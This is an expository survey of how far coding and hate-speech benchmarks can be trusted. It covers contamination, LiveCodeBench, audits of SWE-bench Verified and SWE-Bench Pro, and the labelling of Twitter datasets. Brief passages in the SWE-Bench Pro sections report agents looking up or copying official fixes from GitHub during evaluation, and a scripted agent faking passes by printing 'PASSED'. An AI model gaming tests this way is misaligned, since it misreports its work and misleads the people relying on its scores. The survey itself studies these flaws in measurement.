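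Extra tests expose wrong programs, but they don't fix an unclear description. EvalPlus treats the reference solution as correct, so a program based on a different reading of a vague description still fails. Testing also remains a problem on harder benchmarks. *OJBench* (2025), which uses programming contest problems, reports that every model's score, including those of strong reasoning models such as o4-mini, fell as the number of tests rose.

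### Familiar problems

Better tests don't help if the model saw the solutions during training. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched for HumanEval and MBPP solutions in the Pile and the Stack, two public collections of text and code used to train language models. They chose three model families with public training data: StarCoderBase, trained on the Stack, and Pythia and CodeGen-NL, trained on the Pile.

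The researchers compared each reference solution with every stretch of code of the same length, using a similarity score from 0 to 100 based on edit distance, and kept the 500 closest matches. They then scored those matches with Dolos, a tool for detecting plagiarism in students' programs. Dolos compares the structure of programs, so renaming variables doesn't affect its score. They counted a solution as seen if either score reached 100. By this measure, the Stack contained 18.9% of HumanEval's solutions and 20.8% of MBPP's, even though its creators had tried to remove both benchmarks. The Pile contained 12.2% of HumanEval's and 3.6% of MBPP's.

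Riddell and colleagues then compared each model's accuracy on the 10% of problems with the most similar code in its training data and the 10% with the least. These are the results for the largest model in each family:

| Model and benchmark | Most familiar 10% | Least familiar 10% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase, MBPP | 72.0% | 22.0% | 50.0 |
| Pythia, MBPP | 40.0% | 8.0% | 32.0 |
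| CodeGen-NL, MBPP | 48.0% | 6.0% | 42.0 |
| StarCoderBase, HumanEval | 75.0% | 31.3% | 43.7 |
| Pythia, HumanEval | 56.3% | 0% | 56.3 |
| CodeGen-NL, HumanEval | 62.5% | 0% | 62.5 |

These gaps don't prove that the models memorised the answers, because the most familiar problems may also be the easiest. The solution to one HumanEval problem is `return x + y`, which appears in many programs. Some matches are also false. Dolos gave a similarity score of 100 to a pair of functions, one that counts the positive numbers in a list and one that counts the nines.

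StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems whose solutions were in its training data, the Stack, and 33.8% of the rest. If those 104 problems were simply easier, CodeGen-NL, which was trained on different data, should have done well on them too, but it solved only 11.5% of them, compared with 19.6% of MBPP overall. This is good evidence that having the solutions in its training data helped StarCoderBase a lot on MBPP. The reverse comparison is less clear, because StarCoderBase also did better than usual on the MBPP problems found in the Pile, CodeGen-NL's training data, though there were only 18 of them.

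The question remains open for HumanEval, which has the largest gaps. Of the 20 problems whose solutions were in the Pile, 16 were also in the Stack, so there is no good comparison group. The samples are also small, since 10% of HumanEval is only 16 problems. CodeGen-NL's gap of 62.5 points means that it solved ten of the 16 most familiar problems and none of the 16 least familiar.

StarCoderBase failed to write a function that adds n, n − 2, n − 4 and so on, even though its training data contained the solution at least ten times. Riddell and colleagues suggest that understanding the description was the harder part.

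This kind of search needs access to the training data, which isn't public for most commercial models. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) instead measures how sensitive a model's answers are to small changes in the prompt. The study covers 8 code models and 19 benchmarks, and reports surprisingly little sign of memorisation on CVE-Fixes and Defects4J, two benchmarks that researchers had suspected of leaking into training data.

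### LiveCodeBench and dated problems

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) takes its problems from programming contests, which publish new ones every week or so. Every problem has a date, so researchers can score a model only on problems published after its training data ends, which it can't have memorised. The first version had 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, almost all from the contest sites LeetCode and AtCoder, with an average of 17 tests each.

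The dates also revealed likely contamination. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September, the month DeepSeek models came out. Harder problems in September can't easily explain this, because other models had no comparable drop. The drop was mostly limited to LeetCode, while scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable. Contamination can therefore depend on a problem's source website as well as its date.

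LiveCodeBench also separated models that looked similar on HumanEval+. GPT-4 Turbo led DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter chat model by 4.3 points on HumanEval+ and by 16.2 on LiveCodeBench. A 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ but 26.3% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Many fine-tuned open models did much better on HumanEval+ than on LiveCodeBench, while base models and commercial models did about equally well on both. Jain and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned models had overfitted to HumanEval, perhaps because their training data was less varied.

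Dated problems can still have weak tests. LeetCode keeps its hidden tests private, so the researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to write programs that generate test inputs. They also left out problems with several correct answers, because comparing a program's output with a single expected answer would mark correct programs wrong. This excludes some ordinary programming tasks from the benchmark. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) avoids writing its own tests by submitting programs to contest sites' judging systems, and calls creating good test suites "notoriously hard".

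A new problem can also be a variation on an old one, and it stays new only until the next model trains on it, so researchers need to keep moving to later problems, which leaves them with fewer. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) uses the 175 problems added in LiveCodeBench's sixth release. For a model that solves 80% of them, the 95% interval is about ±6 points, which is wider than the interval for a model that solves 90% of HumanEval.

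### Scores in 2026

The strongest models have saturated HumanEval and MBPP. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026) puts their scores at 95% or higher on both and attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the datasets. Some of these figures are consensus estimates, because developers have stopped publishing scores. Dataset faults are a plausible explanation, since a score of 95% on HumanEval leaves about eight problems unsolved and EvalPlus found 18 faulty reference solutions.

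*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) found no published HumanEval or MBPP scores for four leading models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max). The Indian company Sarvam AI still reports both, and its 30-billion-parameter model scores 92.1% on HumanEval and 92.7% on MBPP. The gap between the leading models and Sarvam's is clearer on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol scores 82.6% and Sarvam's larger model scores 71.7%, although developers may have used different sets of problems.

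Most researchers who still use HumanEval work on smaller or more specialised models. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (October 2026) reports pass@1 on HumanEval for models adapted to Wolof, a West African language. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a study of how to pretrain language models, uses HumanEval, EvalPlus and MBPP. *AnCoder* (2026) tests a code model with an unusual design on HumanEval and MBPP. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) uses the same two benchmarks to study how models repair their own code, but acknowledges that they are easy by 2025 standards.

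These benchmarks can still separate weaker models. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), four open code models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 34.1% and 78.0% on HumanEval+. The two in the middle scored 70.1% and 71.3%, a difference of two problems, which is too small to show which model is better. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), scores on a version of HumanEval for Indian languages ranged from 79.8% to 99.7%, and four were above 97%.

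In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), software engineering researcher Jatin Ganhotra proposes that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. He suggests that developers report how they checked for leaked answers and add a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. For example, when Riddell and colleagues removed the MBPP problems with similar code in each model's training data, StarCoderBase's lead over Pythia shrank from 23.8 points to 13.9.

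## Code generation: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Each HumanEval problem requires writing one short function, but programmers spend much of their working time changing large programs that other people wrote. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests this kind of work with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a real bug report or feature request that the project's developers had already resolved.

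### From a bug report to hidden tests

Open-source projects keep their code in a repository, a store of files with a record of every change. On GitHub, which hosts many of these repositories, users describe a problem in an issue. A developer who has fixed the problem submits a pull request, which usually contains the changed code and new tests. A maintainer, who helps run the project, then decides whether to merge the changes into the main version.

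One issue filed for Django, a toolkit for building websites, was that the login code searched the database even when there was no username. The developers added two lines that stop the search if the username or password is missing. In SWE-bench, the model gets the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix. It works as an agent, so it can open files, run commands and edit code over many steps. It then submits a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove.

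Hidden tests then check the patch. Some failed before the developers' fix and should now pass. The rest passed both before and after that fix, and they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, not to grade anyone else's. A test can therefore be too strict and reject a correct patch because it differs from the original in some detail, or too lenient and accept a patch that doesn't solve the problem. An issue can also be underspecified, leaving out something the tests require.

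### Choosing 500 tasks

In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, looking for vague issues, tests that would reject correct fixes, and tests that could fail because of the computer's set-up, such as the version of Python. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) reports that they filtered out 68.3% of the tasks, which leaves about 540. Of these, 500 became SWE-bench Verified.

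Most of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are small. According to the research group Epoch AI, the engineers estimated that someone familiar with the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They expected only three to take more than four hours.

Verified soon became the standard measure of coding ability in announcements of new models. Its top entries are now too close to rank. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared 29 pairs of leading entries and couldn't reliably rank one above the other in any pair.

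### The audit of February 2026

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's review of the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a separate team rechecked every fault they reported.

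| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a detail that the issue doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check extra functions that the issue leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any fault | 59.4% | 82 |

One of the tasks with strict tests comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. Users wanted its diagram tool to read type hints, which are notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, but that name does not appear in the issue. If a model solves the problem without creating a function by that name, Python will stop with an import error before it runs any of the tests in that file.

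In the sympy task, by contrast, the tests cover too much. The function `nthroot_mod` in sympy, an algebra library, looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue describes a bug where the function misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17. The developers' pull request fixed this and two other problems with the function, and the tests check all three. Models often fixed only the problem described in the issue and failed the task.

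The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that a strong model often failed, and tests that reject correct patches should be more common among those tasks. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the whole benchmark, though the true share may be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models were already within three points of that.

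### Wrong patches that pass

OpenAI's audit was very unlikely to detect lenient tests because the 138 tasks it covered excluded any that o3 solved every time. If a task's tests accept nearly anything, o3 will always pass them, so the audit would have left that task out.

Some tests in SWE-bench Verified are too lenient. *UTBoost* (2025) added new tests and identified 169 wrong patches that the original tests had passed. Counting these patches as failures changed 11 of the 45 positions on the leaderboard. Amazon's agent had led with 55%, followed by an agent called devlo with 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven patches and devlo lost three, so they tied at 53.6%.

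Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used stronger tests to recheck 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted from the 30 leading agents. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. The new tests were too strict in 53 tasks, which Yu and colleagues had to repair, but a few remaining mistakes of this kind wouldn't explain such a large drop.

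Lenient tests may be more common than strict ones. In a collection of Python tasks built like SWE-bench, *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) found that 6.0% were underspecified and 33.9% had inadequate tests. Because strict tests lower a model's score and lenient ones raise it, the two errors partly cancel in the average. The remaining error differs between systems, so the rankings change when researchers correct the tests.

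### Fixes that models remember

The fixes to these projects are public, and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1.

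OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task in Verified. GPT-5 was given the issue, the original fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to elicit details from the other model and could change its approach after every reply. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 itself hadn't revealed the answer.

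All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the issue, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote out the developers' condition for the Django login problem, but this is weak evidence of memorisation. The prompt included part of the issue, from which most programmers could guess the fix, apart from the check for a missing password. Claude's answer is harder to explain by guessing, because it quoted word for word a comment that developers had deleted from Astropy, a library for astronomers. Gemini received only the ID number of another Django task and reproduced the corrected line of code.

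OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model remembered, or compare this with how often the models remembered similar fixes from outside the benchmark. That comparison matters because a model that has read Django's current code will know many of the fixes even if it has never seen SWE-bench. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which leading models reproduced SWE-bench fixes far more often than matching code from elsewhere. Prathifkumar (2025) cites another study, which traced 10.6% of Verified to the training data of StarCoder, an open code model.

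Memorising the fix helps most on tasks with strict tests, since the model can then also reproduce the name the tests require. A model could therefore score higher than 83.6% without being any better at programming. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, asked other developers to do the same and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, built SWE-Bench Pro as a harder successor. The public part has 731 tasks from 11 repositories, written in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. People wrote a fuller description of each task, listing the requirements and the names of any new functions the tests call, so that correct solutions wouldn't fail for using different names. When OpenAI tested whether models had memorised the fixes, it found fewer cases than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete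 fix.

In July 2026, five months after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of all 731 public tasks. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then ran the code and investigated each flagged task several times before a researcher made the final decision. In a separate review, five experienced engineers judged each flagged task. The agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

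The faults included strict tests and underspecified descriptions, as in Verified, but also lenient tests and descriptions that misled the model. The engineers judged each task before seeing the filter's analysis, which makes their count more credible. However, they only saw tasks that the filter had flagged, so they may have expected to find faults. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks, and the estimate will be too low if the filter missed many faulty ones.

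### How a model can score 80.3%

According to the same audit, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This is surprising if about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken, because a score of 80.3% means 587 solved tasks and only about 512 are sound. Even a model that solved every sound task must also have passed about 75 of the 219 broken ones. Scores have risen since then. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, which would require passing at least about 145 of the broken tasks.

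This is partly because models can still pass some "broken" tasks. Lenient tests make a task easier, and the engineers considered them the main fault in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark). Strict tests may require a particular name, but a model may still choose it by following the project's conventions or remembering the fix.

Agents can also look up the answer. When the Center for AI Safety tested models for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, it had to stop agents from searching the repository's history for the later fix or downloading the corrected code from GitHub. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model had copied the official solution on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 make up almost 16% of the benchmark. It isn't clear whether the model that scored 80.3% had the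 same access, so it is unknown how much of its score came from copying.

Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, also tried to repair the benchmark. They reviewed all 731 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the ones their AI auditors had flagged. They removed 89 tasks and repaired 391.

| Fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something that the instruction doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
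| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Grading software or set-up decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 tasks is 66% of the benchmark, but this share isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because more than half of those tasks involve repairs to the grading software, many of which only stopped it from running unrelated tests. The first four rows, where the fault lies in the instruction or the tests, add up to 212 tasks, or 29%, which is close to OpenAI's estimate.

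When an instruction left something out, the engineers added it. One task was to list the applications on a Mac. The hidden test expected the name "Sample", but the instruction led models to answer "Sample.app", and no model had solved the task. After the engineers added that the ".app" ending should be removed, all five systems in the comparison solved it. Before a task could go back into the benchmark, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution also had to solve it from the edited instruction.

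Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version. The *Sage* report lists 76.5% for the same model on the original benchmark. The comparison is rough because the original score may come from a different agent scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. CAIS found that GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% with a command-line-only scaffold and 50.7% with OpenAI's own. Still, the 23-point gap between the two versions suggests that faulty tasks caused most of the strongest model's failures on the original.

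The new version also grades each patch on a clean copy of the repository. Under the old set-up, a scripted agent could get full marks without changing the project's code, by replacing Python with a program that printed "PASSED". These changes don't prevent a model from remembering fixes it saw during training. The benchmark is also saturated for the best models, at 99.4%, although a subset of 51 hard tasks still distinguishes between weaker ones, with scores from 52.9% to 98.0%.

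### An audit of 100 random tasks

The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, an independent auditor published a warning against it, based on an analysis of 100 randomly chosen tasks done with Claude's help. The most common fault the auditor found was lenient tests. In one task from NodeBB, a program for running online forums, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address. Both of the task's tests supplied an email address, so a patch that still required one would pass.

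The auditor also found tests that were wrong. One task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, involves a check that a value is not in a list. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the answer should be "true", but the test expects "false". The original developers later corrected this mistake, but the benchmark had copied the tests from before the correction. In other tasks, the list of requirements gave away some of the work by describing parts of the original solution that no test checked.

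OpenAI's engineers considered lenient tests the main fault in fewer than a tenth of the tasks, and Dan and colleagues found insufficient tests in only 34. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each audit selected its tasks. OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a wrong patch that passes isn't recorded as a failure. A random sample contains easy and hard tasks in their true proportions, so it is better suited to finding lenient tests. But one person audited the random sample with an AI assistant, while five engineers reviewed each task OpenAI flagged.

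### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

These audits all check whether the tests classify patches correctly. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, examined whether the projects' maintainers would accept the patches. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in Verified, reviewed 296 patches by AI models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, from 2025. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

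Because reviewers can be inconsistent, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points lower on average than their test scores, compared with 35 points without it. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Some rejected patches had untidy code or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else in the project or didn't fix the problem at all, failures that the tests should have caught.

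The 68% baseline is uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. An acceptance rate of 34% would be adjusted to 62% with a baseline of 55%, and to 42% with a baseline of 81%. There would probably still be a gap in either case, but its size could change by several points.

METR also points out that its comparison was unfair to the models because they had only one attempt, while a human developer can revise a patch after a review. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The maintainers were reviewing old issues without their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human patches. METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable patches, or that benchmarks are useless for comparing them. It found weak evidence that acceptance rates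 were rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant among models that had been the best of their time.

The general result also holds beyond these three projects. In *SWE-Gate*, Li (2026) built 303 repair tasks from 75 Python repositories and added requirements taken from reviewers' comments. Of 644 patches that passed the ordinary tests, 221 (about a third) failed at least one of these requirements. The requirements were part of the task, so the models' failures weren't due to unstated preferences.

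### One in 27 against 59.4%

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches from 27 issues. They found only one issue (3.7%) where a valid patch had failed the tests. This seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, which found faults in 59.4% of the tasks its engineers reviewed.

OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 had failed repeatedly, so its sample contained a far higher share of faulty tests than the benchmark as a whole. METR's 27 issues came from three projects, and the agents included weaker models that often fail because their patches are wrong. METR's sample couldn't include the pylint or sympy task because it didn't cover those projects.

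OpenAI's engineers also checked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, even if no model had written one, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular patch should be merged. If the tests rejected a patch that fixed the bug but had untidy code, the patch would count as wrongly rejected by OpenAI's standard but not by METR's. Maintainers turned down almost a third of the human patches, so METR's count of wrongly rejected patches is probably too low.

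METR's figure is based on only 27 issues, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 19%. The 82 faulty tasks that OpenAI found are 16% of the benchmark, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that strict tests are rare on most tasks but common on the ones that strong models still fail. Strict tests therefore matter more as models improve, because they cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

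### Names that the tests require

Unstated names are the easiest of these faults to find automatically. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, wrote a program that checks every name, file path and fixed text that a hidden test depends on, and reports any that a model couldn't work out from the task. On tests set aside to evaluate it, about 89% of the items it reported were real faults, and it found about 93% of all such faults.

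The main example was SWE-Milestone, a different benchmark in which agents work through a series of dependent tasks. In this benchmark, 25 of the 98 graded tasks had a test that relied on an unstated name or path. Groups of tests that relied on one failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar groups that did not. Removing the affected tests hardly changed the ranking of the models, although it changed their scores on individual projects. Ding also found that the faulty tests favoured agents that reproduce the original developers' names.

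In four other benchmarks, the problem depended on how the tasks were written. A third or more of the tasks had unstated names when the descriptions came from release notes or language-model summaries, but almost none did when people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests. The ranking on SWE-Milestone was robust, but rankings may not be robust on benchmarks where the leading models are only a point or two apart.

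Benchmarks can address this by telling the model which names to use, as SWE-Bench Pro does, but too much information gives away the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) tested how much to reveal. One task was to give Ansible, a tool for managing computers, a function that chooses a language setting. A short hint gave the function's name, file and inputs. The full hint, 13 times as long, also explained which command to run and which settings to prefer.

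In one experiment, models attempted 68 SWE-Bench Pro tasks with different kinds of hints. With no hints, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 55.9% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 10.3%. With short hints, they solved 73.5% and 29.4%. When DeepSeek also got longer explanations, it solved 72.1% in one version of the experiment, but only 27.9% with another version of the long hints. An LLM judge rated the explanations as revealing much more of the solution than names and inputs did. The exact figures aren't reliable, because the two long-hint results differ so much and each model had only one attempt per task. They still show that the wording of a task can change a score by more than the gap between two generations of models.

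### Tasks written in private

In both audits, OpenAI called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers. ExpertCrowd-SWE is one of the first to appear since then. Vrdoljak and colleagues, who work for the freelance engineering company Toptal, had engineers write 100 tasks for projects the engineers knew well. No task could be based on a bug that already had a public fix. The researchers published 24 tasks and kept 76 private so that model developers can't train on them. LiveCodeBench avoids contamination by using new problems, but its maintainers have to keep replacing them.

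The tasks are much larger than those in Verified. The median solution changes 471 lines, while the human patches in METR's sample changed about 17 on average. The grading is also finer. Each task has a list of weighted criteria, most of them tests, and a patch earns the total weight of the criteria it satisfies. Some criteria are essential, and failing one caps the score, so a patch that would otherwise earn 0.85 gets 0.60 if it fails a criterion with a cap of 0.60. On 14 tasks, a patch also scores 0 if it violates certain conditions, such as leaving the project's own tests alone.

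| Model | Score (95% interval) | Attempts with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 ± 4.7 | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 ± 5.5 | 23.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 ± 3.7 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 ± 4.3 | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 ± 3.7 | 3.0% |

The difference between the top two is not statistically significant, but the benchmark clearly separates the others. On DeepSWE, another benchmark of newly written tasks, four of these models (all except Fable) scored within 0.9 points of each other. Part of the larger spread comes from partial credit and part from the choice of tasks. The researchers picked the final 100 because they were difficult for current models, which guaranteed low scores, as with the Last Translation Benchmark.

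Newly written tasks can still have overly strict tests. *TestJack* (2026) found underspecified descriptions in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, although the tests didn't always check the missing requirement. For ExpertCrowd-SWE, Vrdoljak and colleagues made sure that the official solution gets full marks and an unchanged repository gets none. They also tried a different correct solution, which is what reveals overly strict tests, but only on 35 of the 100 tasks. The projects are public, so models have probably seen the surrounding code.

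### Audit trails

Outsiders can't inspect 76 private tasks, so they have to trust the company that wrote them. This conflicts with the audit trail that Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish, which would list the tasks that reviewers removed and any unstated names or behaviour that the tests require. Ganhotra wants the same rule to apply to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE without describing the tasks or giving results for other companies' models.

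Some developers already add warnings to their own scores. OpenAI put an asterisk on GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro result because of evidence that models had memorised some of the tasks, and Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. These warnings don't show how much lower the scores would be on tasks the models hadn't memorised.

To calculate that, researchers need to know which tasks are faulty, but Ganhotra notes that OpenAI never published its task-by-task results for either benchmark. As a result, *One to More, More to One* (2026), which reports scores on a cleaned version of SWE-Bench Pro, removes only tasks with published evidence of a fault, 113 in all. Of these, 112 came from another researcher's public audit and one from OpenAI's, which had judged at least 200 tasks to be broken.

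## Hate speech: datasets gathered from Twitter

A hate speech benchmark depends on which posts researchers collect and how people label them. Hateful posts are rare, and a random sample gives a detector few examples to learn from, so most researchers have searched for them instead. Three collections of English tweets, published from 2016 to 2018, became standard, and each was gathered with a different search method.

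### How the tweets were found

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, first searched Twitter by hand for slurs and for terms about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities. From the results they chose 17 search terms. Some were slurs and others were topics, such as "islam terrorism" and "MKR" (the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, which prompted sexist comments about its female contestants). Over two months they collected 136,052 tweets and labelled 16,914 of them as racist, sexist or neither. A gender studies student then reviewed the labels.

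Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, started from Hatebase, a list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. They found 33,458 Twitter users who had used terms from the list, downloaded those users' 85.4 million tweets, and drew about 25,000 at random from the ones that contained a listed term. At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither, and the majority label was used. Only 5% of the tweets were labelled as hate speech. The list was a poor guide to hate speech, partly because it included words like "charlie" and "bird".

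Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, relied least on searching. They collected 32 million tweets by recording a 1% sample of all Twitter traffic for 11 days in 2017. Their final set has 70,000 tweets drawn at random and 10,000 "boosted" tweets, each containing an offensive word and rated strongly negative in tone by an automatic measure. Five crowd workers labelled each tweet. In the boosted part, nearly half of the judgements were "abusive" or "hateful", compared with about 4% in a random sample of the same size.

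| Dataset | Tweets | Who labelled them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 16,914 | The two researchers, with one reviewer | 20% sexist, 12% racist |
| Davidson and colleagues | 24,802 | Three or more crowd workers per tweet | 5% hate speech, 76% offensive |
| Founta and colleagues | 80,000 | Five crowd workers per tweet | 7.5% of judgements hateful, 11% abusive |

Waseem and Hovy didn't balance their data because they wanted it to be realistic. But nearly a third of their tweets are hateful, and the proportion is that high only because of how they searched for tweets.

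### What counts as hateful

The three groups also defined hate speech differently. Waseem and Hovy counted a tweet as hateful if it met any of 11 criteria, such as using a sexist or racial slur or criticising a minority without a well-founded argument. Davidson's group defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that is meant to humiliate or insult its members. They told their workers that an offensive word alone doesn't make a tweet hate speech. Founta's definition also covers attacks on individuals, and it lists the grounds that count, such as race, religion, disability and gender.

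A tweet that uses a sexist slur as a casual insult meets the first of Waseem and Hovy's criteria. Davidson's annotators usually labelled such tweets offensive, and Founta's could choose "abusive". Davidson's group criticised Waseem and Hovy's dataset for failing to separate hate speech from offensive language. Because the labelling rules differ, a detector trained on one dataset can be marked wrong on another for following the rules it learned.

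Founta and colleagues tested how well people could tell such categories apart before choosing their final labels. They began with seven, including offensive, abusive, aggressive and cyberbullying. When 10 to 20 workers labelled each of 88 inappropriate tweets, they disagreed about most of them. The researchers merged the first three labels into "abusive" and dropped cyberbullying, which workers rarely chose and which involves repeated behaviour that a single tweet can't show. They kept "hateful" separate, although workers still sometimes confused it with "abusive".

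Waseem and Hovy's reviewer worked from their criteria but still disagreed with them about what was sexist. They had labelled a rude comment about a contestant's lemon tarts as sexist, and she thought it wasn't. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.84, but she was reviewing existing labels, which probably made agreement more likely.

In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful or abusive language in 36 languages. Of these, 23 have no definition, 71 use an existing one and 41 have a new one. The survey also recorded whether each definition divides hate speech into subtypes, names a basis for the hatred (such as race or religion) and refers to the speaker's intent. About 60% of the stated definitions name a basis. Waseem and Hovy's definition includes subtypes and intent but no basis, while Founta's includes all three.

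An earlier survey had called for shared definitions and benchmarks. Wang and colleagues argue that a complete definition may not exist, and that researchers should instead explain the assumptions behind their own. This is reasonable advice for people who build datasets, since a forum for teenagers and a court may need different rules. But it makes leaderboards harder to interpret, because equal scores on two datasets may be for different tasks.

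### Precision, recall and the base rate

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, according to the labels, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector flags. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average is 0.5.

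Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of posts that are hateful in the first place. Suppose a detector flags 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These are its results on 10,000 posts:

| Hateful posts in the sample | Hateful posts flagged | Other posts flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (30%) | 2,700 | 350 | 88.5% | 0.89 |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 495 | 15.4% | 0.26 |

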